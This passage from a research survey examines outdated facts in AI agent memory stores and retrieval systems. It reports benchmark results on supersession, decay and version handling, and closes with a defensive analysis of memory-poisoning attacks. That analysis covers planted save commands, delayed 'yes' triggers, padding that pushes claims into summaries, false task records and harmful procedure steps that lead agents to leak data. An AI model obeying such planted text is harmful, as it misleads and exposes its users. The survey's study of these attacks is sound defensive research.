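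| Type of change | Plain retrieval, free to decline | Plain retrieval, forced to answer | MemStrata, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| Versions of dependencies | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 30% | 35% | 0% |

Plain retrieval did best on version numbers, probably because the model guessed that the higher number was newer. When the model was allowed to decline, it often did with plain retrieval, and it answered 20% to 43% of the questions correctly, compared with 95% to 100% with MemStrata. MemStrata's average accuracy fell from 99% to 33% when Yadav switched off its supersession rule and left the rest of the system almost unchanged. On facts that never changed, MemStrata did about as well as plain retrieval.

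These results show that the rule works when facts fit it, but they probably overstate its value in practice. Yadav works for the company that sells MemStrata, and every fact in the main tests was a template with a single changing value. On a set written in freer prose, the system extracted facts cleanly in about 44% of cases, against 97% for the renamed functions. It answered 62% of that set's questions correctly, while ordinary retrieval with a reranker answered 74%. Yadav considered this set a flawed test and left it out of the main results, but an agent's notes are probably more like it than like the templates.

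The comparison also put plain retrieval at a disadvantage, because it had no information about the order of the statements. In tests with a model of 4 billion weights, Qin and Lu added order numbers to a store that keeps every version. This raised accuracy on questions about a single fact from 71–86% to 90–94%, about the same as their own system, which retires old values. Order numbers weren't enough when a fact had changed many times. After eight changes to an object's location, they raised accuracy from 25.0% to 64.3%, while a store that updated the location at each change was always right.

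### Re-indexing what has changed

For documents, the simplest remedy is to update the index when the files change. The program saves a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, and compares it with a new one at each check. If the hashes differ, it replaces the file's chunks, and if the file is gone, it deletes them. This can be quick on one computer. OpenClaw, for example, reindexes memory files within seconds of a change.

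Replacing every chunk after a small edit is wasteful. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) describes SmartVector, which records where each chunk starts and ends in its file. It compares the old and new text and re-embeds only the chunks that overlap the edit, which cut the re-embedding work for a one-word change by 77%. If the splitter counts tokens from the beginning of the file, inserting a paragraph near the top changes the boundaries of every later chunk, and the saving can disappear.

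Re-indexing corrects only text that comes directly from a source the program can check. When a price list changes, re-indexing doesn't update meeting minutes that quote the old price, or a note the agent wrote after reading the old list. SmartVector tries to address this by linking related chunks. When one changes, it lowers the confidence scores of the chunks that depend on it by 0.15 and of the chunks that depend on those by 0.075, and flags them all for review. It doesn't determine which are wrong, so it lowers the scores of correct chunks too.

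### Expiry dates and fading

If the program can't tell whether a source has changed, it can give each item an expiry time and fetch it again after that. Expiry times are the standard way to keep cached data reasonably fresh, but Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* that they are impractical when data has to be very fresh. The formula above suggests why. With *r* = 0.05, keeping the stale share to 1% requires refreshing items about every ten hours, or about every hour if they change ten times as often.

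An offline device can't fetch a replacement when an item expires, so the device must either stop using text that may still be correct or use text that may be wrong. The best compromise is probably to return the item with its date and let the user decide. Expiry works well for facts with a known end date, such as a quote valid until 30 June, but most notes have no such date.

Other systems let old items fade gradually. Xu ranks them by a weighted sum:

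score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × freshness + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links to other items

Freshness starts at 1 and halves every 30 days. It drops to 0.05 if the item is outside its stated period of validity. Confidence starts at a level set by the source, for example 0.90 for a policy document and 0.30 for a chat message. It also halves every 30 days, with adjustments for use and feedback. On a synthetic set of company policies, this scoring cut stale answers from 35.0% to 13.3%.

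However, age is a poor guide to whether a fact still holds. Suppose the user recorded a nut allergy 90 days ago and now asks about booking a restaurant. The allergy note has a similarity of 0.9 to the question, while an unrelated note from today has a similarity of 0.4. If both notes started with a confidence of 0.85 and have no links or feedback, the allergy note scores 0.37 and the unrelated one 0.60. Xu recommends tuning the weights for each kind of collection, but no single rate of fading suits both lasting facts, such as allergies, and short-lived ones, such as meeting rooms.

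### Version graphs

Manuals, contracts and software documentation often have version numbers, which a program can use to separate old text from new. *VersionRAG*, by Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), has a language model read the title and version from the first pages of each document. The program groups the versions of each document, puts them in order and links each version to its chunks in a graph. It also compares consecutive versions and stores a description of every change. A model classifies each question as being about the content of a version, the list of versions or a change between them, and the program searches the matching part of the graph.

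Huwiler and colleagues wrote 100 questions about 34 software documents, and 60 of the questions depended on the version. The choice of language model greatly affected the results.

| Language model | Plain retrieval | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 58% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 55% |

The often-quoted gain from 58% to 90% therefore needed a model too large for most personal devices, and the smallest model gained only eight points. Building the graph with the 70B model and answering with the 8B one gave 68%, so a firm could improve results on laptops by preparing the graph on a server. VersionRAG also found 60% of changes that no changelog mentioned, while the other methods found at most 10%, but only ten questions tested this.

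VersionRAG depends on version labels that it can find and put in order. It may fail if the version appears only in the file name, or if versions are labelled with dates or code names instead of numbers. Emails, chats and an agent's notes have no version numbers.

### Ledgers with two dates

A two-time ledger records when a fact was true and also when the store learned of it. Database designers call this a bi-temporal design. Suppose Northfield moved its account on 1 March, but the firm's agent heard about it only on 20 March:

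| Northfield's account | True from | True until | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ending 2210 | 10 January | 1 March | 10 January |
| ending 7755 | 1 March | – | 20 March |

The ledger shows that 7755 was the right account on 5 March but that the store didn't yet contain it, which explains why a payment made that day went to the old account, 2210. Neither fact can be recovered from a store that overwrites 2210 with 7755.

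Agent memory systems use simplified versions of this. Engram, the system described in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), keeps the old fact when a new one replaces it, but sets the old fact's end date to the moment the new one arrived. It uses a language model only for ambiguous cases. In the example above, it would presumably record that 2210 was right until 20 March. MemStrata also goes by order of arrival. If the user imports last year's correspondence into such a store today, an old account number could replace the current one.

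The rule of preferring the newest value also doesn't check whether that value is true, as *MemTxn* (2026) acknowledges of its own version. The fraudster's letter from earlier would replace the genuine account, and searches would then return only the false one. With plain retrieval, the model might see both.

A system can reverse such mistakes if it keeps retired facts and has a way to restore them. Qin and Lu tested this with 140 cases in which a wrong update changed an object's recorded location and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original location. Their system restored the original every time, while a version that deleted old values never could. Graphiti, the two-time memory behind the product Zep, kept the original in every case but never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening a fact it has marked as ended.

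Until somebody notices the mistake, though, the correct fact is missing from every search. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) used synthetic memories to test how leaving out facts labelled as outdated affected accuracy, compared with including everything. With perfect labels, leaving them out raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points in three models. At the highest error rate tested, when half of the labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Between 67% and 76% of the labels, depending on the model, had to be correct for the two approaches to be equally accurate. Dropping a current fact also did more harm than keeping an outdated one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 20% error rate, the gain was 18.0 points when the mislabelled facts were outdated ones that stayed in, and 4.7 when they were current ones that were left out.

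A program can avoid permanent mistakes by keeping every version in the store and choosing among them after each search. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.8 points from extracting the candidates and then choosing among them by a fixed rule. But the method works only for data with explicit serial numbers or dates, and it did not improve results on LongMemEval, a set of questions about chat histories.

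### Facts that don't fit the form

Supersession rules assume that the old and new facts have the same subject and relation and differ only in value, but in ordinary language people rarely refer to a subject by the same name twice. When Qin and Lu ran their system on LongMemEval, a 35-billion-parameter model extracted 20,141 facts, which were stored under 18,050 headings. Most facts had a heading to themselves, and old values survived under slightly different names. Merging similar headings more readily cut stale answers from 20.4% to 13.0%, but also lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 57.7%, presumably because it merged some facts that were different.

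Small models make this harder. In the smallest store tested, Graphiti correctly answered 15% of questions about single facts when a 4-billion-parameter model extracted the facts, and 77% when a 35-billion-parameter model did. A ledger may therefore work much less well than published results suggest on a phone or laptop that extracts its own facts.

A program can also mistake an addition for a replacement. If a user mentions seeing one film in May and another in June, both messages are needed to answer "How many films have I watched?" When Qin and Lu removed apparently outdated messages before answering every question in the set, accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 29.3% to 15.2%. In the earlier Northfield example, a program that treats the escrow account for orders above €10,000 as a new value for "Northfield's account" would retire the ordinary account, although both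 are still in use.

Changes are hardest to catch when one fact makes a different kind of fact untrue. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, so a rule that compares subjects and relations finds no conflict. But the agent should stop suggesting bike routes for a while.

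Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one outdated without saying so. Mem0, a widely used memory system, answered 8.3% of the questions correctly and Zep 6.0%, both with GPT-4o mini as the language model. GPT-4o mini without any memory system scored 8.7% when it read the conversations directly, and the best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. The failures came partly from how the systems update stored entries. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems at 17.8%, found the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases when the new message arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

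Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that checks for such knock-on effects. It sorts facts about the user into fixed areas of life, such as health and travel. When something changes in one area, a language model reviews older facts in the areas the change could affect and decides whether to keep, replace or retire them. With GPT-4o mini, the prototype raised the overall score to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that mentioned the outdated fact. For ordinary requests that didn't mention it, such as one for a commuting plan, the prototype accounted for the change in only 32% to 43% of cases.

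## Do models notice that retrieved text is out of date?

Outdated text in a store would do little harm if the language model recognised and ignored it. The model can compare a passage with what it learned in training and with the rest of its context. Researchers call a contradiction with either a knowledge conflict. The model may have learned the current version of a public fact, such as a medical guideline, in training, but it can notice an outdated private fact, such as Northfield's account number, only if something else in the context reveals it.

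### Old documents against the model's own knowledge

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 questions whose official answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, US courts deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws for four decades, until the Supreme Court ended this in 2024. The outdated documents were correct when they appeared, and no attacker planted them, despite the word "poisoning" in the title.

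Each model first answered without any document. Ahmed and colleagues kept only the questions it got right, added one outdated document and measured

flip rate = (answers that became wrong) / (answers that were right without the document)

This excludes mistakes that the model would have made anyway. The document was a single line with a year and a recommendation, so it offered few clues about whether it still applied. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the final human labels in 92.5% of 200 cases.

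The table shows the flip rate for each prompt on the roughly 50 medical questions that each of two small models could answer unaided.

| Heading of the document | Instruction to follow it | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | No | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current", with year | No | 34% | 61% |
| Year only | Yes | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current", with year | Yes | 66% | 76% |

The instruction told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The higher rates therefore partly measure instruction-following, and 30% and 37% are better estimates of the effect of an outdated document alone. Without the instruction, the "most current" label raised Qwen's flip rate from 37% to 61%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the label doesn't cause the effect, which is true when the instruction is present. A program that puts a heading such as "latest information"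 above everything it retrieves might do similar harm.

Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, the 70-billion-weight Llama model had the highest flip rate of any model and subject, 91% in medicine, and the lowest, 17% in software. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which prompt GPT-5.5 received. It probably included the instruction, since that was their standard wording, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would abandon as many correct answers without it.

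A model's own knowledge is often out of date too, so distrusting all retrieved text would be a poor remedy. Without documents, the 12 models in the main test scored 88% to 100% on medical advice that had changed long ago, but 61% to 90% on more recent changes. When six models received a current document, they corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong. That range comes from the prompt with the instruction, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 37%.

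A model can also label a document as outdated and still follow it. In a separate prompt, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models whether each medical document was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labeled all 87 outdated documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. It could answer 53 questions unaided, but got 35 of these wrong when the prompt told it to follow the outdated document. Qwen labeled most of the outdated documents uncertain and did no better.

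### Dates and end dates

Ahmed and colleagues next kept the old text fixed and changed only the date of the question. They used 50 reversals with a known end date and asked each question twice, once for a day when the text still applied and once for a day when it no longer did. For the court rule, the dates could be 2020 and 2025. The model chose between the old and the new answer, and the score was

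gap = (share of old answers while the text applied) − (share of old answers afterwards)

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two other versions, the prompt included either a sentence or a small table showing when the text stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
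| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With an end date, the model only has to compare two dates, and the large models did this almost perfectly. Without one, it must have learned in training that the rule changed, and when. Every model answered all 50 questions, including any about changes it had never learned of, which may explain some of the failures in the first column. But an agent's model can't rely on training to detect changes in most private facts either.

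In the two large models, Ahmed and colleagues also copied the internal state at the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other. This moved the answer strongly towards the one that fit the copied date, but copying the state at the document's date had almost no effect. The parts of the model responsible for this effect were also involved in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

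This suggests that, in an agent's store, recording when each note was written helps less than recording when its fact stops being true. For most facts, though, the end date becomes known only when a newer fact arrives, and by then the program can leave the old one out. The models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop also made poor use of end dates.

Dates can help before the text reaches the model, too. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker that takes the four passages most similar to the question and scores each one:

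score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions a replacement

Recency ranges from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. The table shows flip rates when all the dates were correct.

| Subject and model | Similarity search | With the re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 54% |
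| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The gains were between 4.6 and 10.0 points, and more than half of the answers still flipped. This may be partly because of how recency is scaled. In an index that spans 35 years, a document four years newer than another scores only 0.06 higher for recency, so an older document that matches slightly better can still outrank it. Without dates, the change in flip rate ranged from a 4-point drop to a 1-point rise. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document in any subject, which was worse than similarity search alone.

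### Old and new versions side by side

Two versions of a fact have almost the same embedding, so a search often returns both, and the model only needs to choose the current one. Poikarayil and colleagues found that small models often chose the outdated value, and that a longer context made the choice harder. As the retrieved statements grew from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was always among them.

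Newer models seem to handle outdated text better. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, used 144 questions about fast-changing facts and real web pages with dates. Given only pages that support the right answer, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% and Qwen3.8-27B 70.1%. Adding outdated pages lowered each score by only about 6 points. When some of the added pages instead answered a slightly different question, such as one about a US record rather than the world record, scores fell by 15.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3 for Qwen. Deliberately false pages lowered scores much more.

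The models relied partly on the dates to choose between pages. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the outdated and the correct pages, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone have little effect, but they gave their models a single document, with no newer one to compare it with. A date probably helps a model much more in choosing between two versions than in judging whether a single version is still correct. If so, a search that returns only the old version is more dangerous than one that returns both, at least with a capable model.

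The wording of a correction can also determine whether a model uses it. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a text of about 6,000 tokens containing one outdated fact, and a one-sentence correction. Each question required combining two facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model got right from a corrected text and wrong from the outdated one, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the correction.

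The model used the correction about a third of the time. When the correction was one of 512 updates, the rate dropped to 9%, or 24% if a search first picked out the most relevant updates. But when a lone correction repeated the question and presented the new value as the verified answer, the model used it 92% of the time. An agent could save its corrections in this form, although it would have to guess the question in advance. The model also adopted a false value 88% of the time when the update named the question, so this form doesn't show that a correction is true.

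### Changes that nobody states outright

The tests so far all state the new fact explicitly. Chao and colleagues call the changes in their STALE scenarios implicit conflicts, because the later message never denies or corrects the earlier one. In half the scenarios, both messages concern the same fact. For instance, a user living in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as with the cyclist's broken leg.

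Each scenario comes with three questions:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request mentions neither message but depends on the change, for example a request for this week's commuting plan.

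The plain language models read the whole history, about 150,000 tokens in 50 sessions, without retrieval, so their failures can't come from a search that missed the new message. Where a model's maximum context was too short, Chao and colleagues removed unrelated sessions and kept both key messages. The memory systems had to store and retrieve the messages, and all of them ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. The study's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem* by icedreamc, adds results for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

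| System | Same fact: direct | Same fact: false premise | Same fact: request | Related fact: direct | Related fact: false premise | Related fact: request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 21 | 9 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
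| LightMem (GPT-4o mini) | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| CUPMem (GPT-4o mini) | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 |

When both messages concerned the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, recognised the change in 92% of cases when asked directly, but in only 30% when the question assumed the old fact was still true. It could evidently work out that the fact had changed, but often did so only when the question prompted it to check. In practice, users who have forgotten a change, or never knew of it, will ask questions that assume the old fact.

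Some of the failures on these questions are debatable, though. A cyclist with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for the bike, yet an answer that simply provides one counts as wrong. In another example, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. This is supposed to show that they no longer live in Portland, but they could also be travelling. The automatic grader was also slightly strict, rejecting about one in six acceptable answers to ordinary requests when checked against human labels.

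### Retrieved but not used

The memory system LightMem often failed even when it retrieved the message containing the change. For direct questions and those with a false premise, that message was among the 20 entries it retrieved in 77.5% of cases. In those cases, it got 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the false-premise questions wrong. For ordinary requests, it retrieved the message in 67.8% of cases and failed in 78.6% of those.

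Ranking is part of the problem. The old message ranked first for 88.2% of direct questions and the new one for 5.2%, presumably because a question about cycling to work resembles the old message about cycling to work. For ordinary requests, the old message ranked first only 25.5% of the time, but LightMem still usually failed. It had rarely marked old entries for updating when new ones arrived, so both versions reached the model with nothing to show which was current.

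In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, LightMem correctly answered that the user had moved. But when asked for resources in the user's Seattle neighbourhood, it ranked the old Seattle entry first and no Austin entry higher than tenth, and it began its answer with advice for Seattle.

CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, reviews older facts whenever something changes and tries to resolve such conflicts before a question arrives. It marks each old fact as active or stale. If it detects that a value is no longer safe to use but can't determine what replaced it, it marks the current value as unknown. When a question arrives, it checks the question's assumptions against these marks and rejects any that are stale.

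CUPMem did far better than any other system in the table on questions with a false premise, but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Several of its fixed areas of life, such as health, routine and current goals, resemble the categories Chao and colleagues used to generate the scenarios. They drew up the two lists independently, but CUPMem may do less well on facts outside its areas.

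*TRACE* (2026) reports better results for a later memory system running on a Gemini model. The system scored 91% and 90% on two groups of 64 scenarios in which a change undermines a related fact, and about as well on the ordinary requests alone. The language model may account for much of this, since a simpler method in the same comparison, Static, scored 78% and 70%.

### Facts that depend on other facts

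STALE requires the model to infer the link between two facts using common sense. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which the user has stated the link. In the Cascade task, the user gives a rule, such as switching to a certain medicine if they develop high blood pressure, and later reports having it. The right answer is then the new medicine. In the Absence task, the user says that one fact depends on another, for instance that their commuting time depends on where they live, and then moves without giving a new time. The right answer is that the time is now uncertain.

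Jung and colleagues tested six memory systems on 100 sets of conversations of about 35,000 tokens each, using GPT-4.1 mini as the language model. A system earned credit only if it also answered correctly before the change. On average, the systems got 3% of Cascade questions and 1% of Absence questions right. Embedding search over chunks of the conversations, the closest of the six to a plain vector database, reproduced 96% of individual facts exactly but scored 4% on Cascade and 0% on Absence, so good recall of single facts doesn't show that a system can handle changes.

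Failures occurred in both the search and the answer. In a case that Jung and colleagues traced in detail, keyword search never retrieved the change. Embedding search retrieved it, but the model still gave the old value. Raising *k* to 20 or 40 left Cascade scores near zero, even though the context then contained both the rule and the change in 45% of the Cascade failures.

The standard prompt may have contributed, because it asked only for a value. A prompt that listed the steps (find the rule, check whether its source changed, then answer) raised embedding search's scores to 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence. However, using that prompt for every question cut exact recall from 95% to 55%. The difficulty is also partly in the reasoning itself, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached 60% on Cascade and 81% on Absence when given only the relevant facts.

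The best result came from Claude Opus 4.7 managing a single text file as its memory, with Sonnet 4 writing the answers. This setup scored 32% on Cascade and 59% on Absence in a smaller test of 20 sets of conversations. When Opus saved a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on. When new information changed a fact, Opus looked for notes that mentioned it and corrected the dependent facts, so a later search found the new value directly.

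This cost $4.54 per set of conversations, about 70 times the $0.065 for GPT-4.1 mini. Exact recall fell from 95% to 60%. The same model barely helped Mem0 or Graphiti, which break text into short separate facts and lose phrases such as "this depends on where I live". An agent that saves whole sentences about such dependencies may therefore handle later changes better than one that saves only short facts.

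### Newer models, and answers that lead to actions

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies of outdated text were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *MemoryTax* (2026) tested memory systems with models released since mid-2026, but its questions were about past sessions in general, not specifically about facts that had changed. Mem0 scored 78% with GPT-4o mini and 95% with Claude Opus 5.5, while Zep scored 43% and 87% with the same two models. The low scores of memory systems on STALE may therefore be largely due to GPT-4o mini. Opus 5.5 also scored 95% when it read the full history, and coding agents using it scored 97% to 99%, so a strong model may not need a separate memory system for histories of this length.

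All these tests grade written answers and advice, not tool calls. An agent with an outdated note about a meeting room could still book the right room if it checked the calendar first. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this with a calendar tool that always returns the correct room, so an outdated note causes harm only if the agent follows it over the tool's result.

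## How does hostile text get into the store?

How hard it is for an attacker to plant text in the store depends on what the attacker can reach. Published attacks rely on very different assumptions about this access, so their success rates mean little unless the reader knows what was assumed.

### What the attacker can reach

The weakest attacker can only put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. This attacker can't see the store, use the agent or choose what the user asks later. Dash and colleagues assume such an attacker, who also doesn't know which model the agent runs on. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, limit the attacker to emails and calendar invitations. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, let the attacker publish a document and wait for a user to give it to an agent. In *MemoryGraft*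 (2025), the attacker controls a file such as a software project's README, and in *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker controls the result of a single tool call. In all of these studies, the agent itself has to save the text to the store.

An attacker who can send the agent questions can tell from its answers whether an attempt is working. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user can mislead another by sending the agent questions if both share its memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker first has to get into the victim's account.

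If an attacker can add text to a document source that a program indexes, that text can enter the store without a model having to select it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) gives the example of editing Wikipedia pages that a system will index. Its attacker can neither read the database nor query the language model. The fraudster's letter about Northfield's account enters the store in the same way.

The strongest assumption about an attacker is that they have access to the store itself. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker inserts entries directly and can inspect the embedding model. The attack also needs a later request to contain a trigger, a special phrase that causes the agent to retrieve the planted entry. Chen and colleagues argue that such access is realistic when a third party hosts the memory or when nobody checks the knowledge base. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) gives a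 misconfigured database and a stolen backup as other ways to get direct access. On a personal device, other software might be able to write to the database file.

For a personal agent, the weakest attacker is probably the most important, because anyone can send an email.

### Four ways an agent writes memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes long-term memory, according to what starts the write and what decides its content.

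The simplest channel is an explicit instruction to remember something. As in prompt injection, the model can mistake a sentence on a web page for a request from the user. For instance, a page might contain an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor login. In a delayed version, the instruction is to save some text as soon as the user says "yes" or "ok". When the user then says "yes" to a harmless question, the agent treats this as approval to save the text.

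Many agents also have a standing rule from the developer to save whatever seems relevant or important, so planted text doesn't need to include a command to save it. A false statement in a network manual about where staff should re-enter their passwords looks like useful knowledge, and the model can't reliably identify which text in its context a statement came from. The planted text can also imitate the agent's own records. A file might describe an earlier job as a success and include a step that downloads settings from the attacker's server. The agent saves this as a precedent and repeats the step next time. *MemoryGraft* relies on the same tendency to copy past successes.

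The third channel is compaction, in which the agent summarises its context when it fills up or a session ends. The prompt for the summary usually doesn't include an instruction to separate the user's words from outside text. A document that makes the same claim several times in different words has a good chance of getting it into the summary, because repetition makes the claim look important. An attacker can also make the document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context. The summary may then list the claim next to things the user said, without marking where each came from.

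Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, does this, but OpenClaw doesn't. If a planted document leads Hermes to take a harmful step during a task, the procedure includes that step. Hermes saves the procedure without checking its content and refines it after later runs, treating every step that caused no error as validated. The absence of an error is weak evidence that a step is safe, since sending a file to a stranger normally causes no error.

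Once an agent decides to save something, it typically writes it to the store without any further check. When the agent retrieves the text in a later session, the text appears as the agent's own memory, so the model has even less indication that it may be unreliable than when it was on a web page.

### Measuring both steps

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often planted text gets into memory and how often it then affects a later session. Its 3,240 cases cover six attack classes, with 240 cases in the class that plants a step in a procedure and 600 in each of the others. Each case gives the agent an everyday task, such as handling email or browsing the web, and outside text that contains the planted content.

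After the first session, a language model checks whether any entry in memory carries the attacker's instruction, even in different words. The write rate is the share of cases in which one does. In those cases, a new session opens with a related question, and the language model checks whether the agent's answer or action reflects the instruction. The share of those cases in which it does is called the influence rate here. Dash and colleagues call it the retrieval success rate, but the instruction must also show in the agent's answer or action, beyond being retrieved.

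The tests used OpenClaw and Hermes, which can both run on a user's own machine, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "both" is the write rate multiplied by the influence rate, which gives the share of all attempts that affected the later session.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: influence | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: write | Hermes: influence | Hermes: both |
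|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
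| Harmful step in a procedure | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

For direct commands, the calculation is 0.183 × 0.442 ≈ 0.08 on OpenClaw and 0.427 × 0.863 ≈ 0.37 on Hermes. The write rate alone can be misleading, because OpenClaw saved commands that wait for a "yes" almost four times as often as direct ones, but both kinds affected later sessions about equally often.

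Dash and colleagues found that attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, get into OpenClaw's memory more often on average than disguised ones. However, OpenClaw saved false records of past tasks more often than direct commands. Disguised attacks are also harder to catch, because prompt-injection detectors often miss text that contains no command.

### Why Hermes was easier to poison

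Both agents used the same model, so the difference in their write rates must come from the programs around it. Hermes has a much looser rule about what to save, and its compaction threshold is only 2,200 characters, which hostile text easily reaches. The write rates differ most for false facts, which an agent saves only if its rule is loose enough.

Hermes also copies its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw's model sees saved memory only if it calls the search tool. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, its main memory file also loads at the start, so a planted line there would presumably have more influence. The study didn't vary the saving rule and the loading method separately, so it can't show how much each contributes.

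Huang and colleagues provide some independent support for the role of automatic loading. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with the same three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max). Claude Code loads the start of its memory file in every session. Their documents contained a quiz question, a planted rule and a request to save the rule. Under the rule, the agent was to leak information during a later task, for example by inviting the attacker to a calendar event.

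Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of attempts and OpenClaw in 73.7%. But once the rule was in memory, Claude Code leaked information in 81.7% of later sessions and OpenClaw in 55.5%. None of the models came from Anthropic, so these figures may not apply to Claude Code as most people use it.

Claude Code also saved the rule more often when the request read as if the user had written it. In a separate comparison, it did so in 83.0% of attempts with that wording and 48.1% with impersonal wording. This fits the idea that the model mistakes outside text for the user's own words, but on OpenClaw the wording made almost no difference.

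Some agents save every incoming message. Torres and colleagues simulated office assistants that do this, using five existing memory systems and four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried 16 attacks, such as an email claiming that a colleague's address had changed. On average, the planted content got into memory in about 98% of attempts and changed what the agent did about 60% of the time.

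Of the memory systems, only Mem0 and ExpeL ever failed to store the planted content, because they transform messages before saving them. ExpeL was also the least affected later. It stores records of past tasks, and Torres and colleagues suggest that models treat these as examples rather than facts. The assistants' memories covered only a simulated working week, so there were few other emails to retrieve instead of the planted one.

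In these studies, a false statement got into memory 8% of the time on OpenClaw, 65% of the time on Hermes, and nearly always when the agent saved everything. The studies used different models and attacks, but the order is consistent with the agent's rule for what to save mattering most.

### Limits of the benchmark

MPBench tested only one model, and others may save more or less of the hostile text. For email, Slack and web browsing, it placed that text next to the user's request, in a block labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The agent had instructions to treat the text as untrusted.

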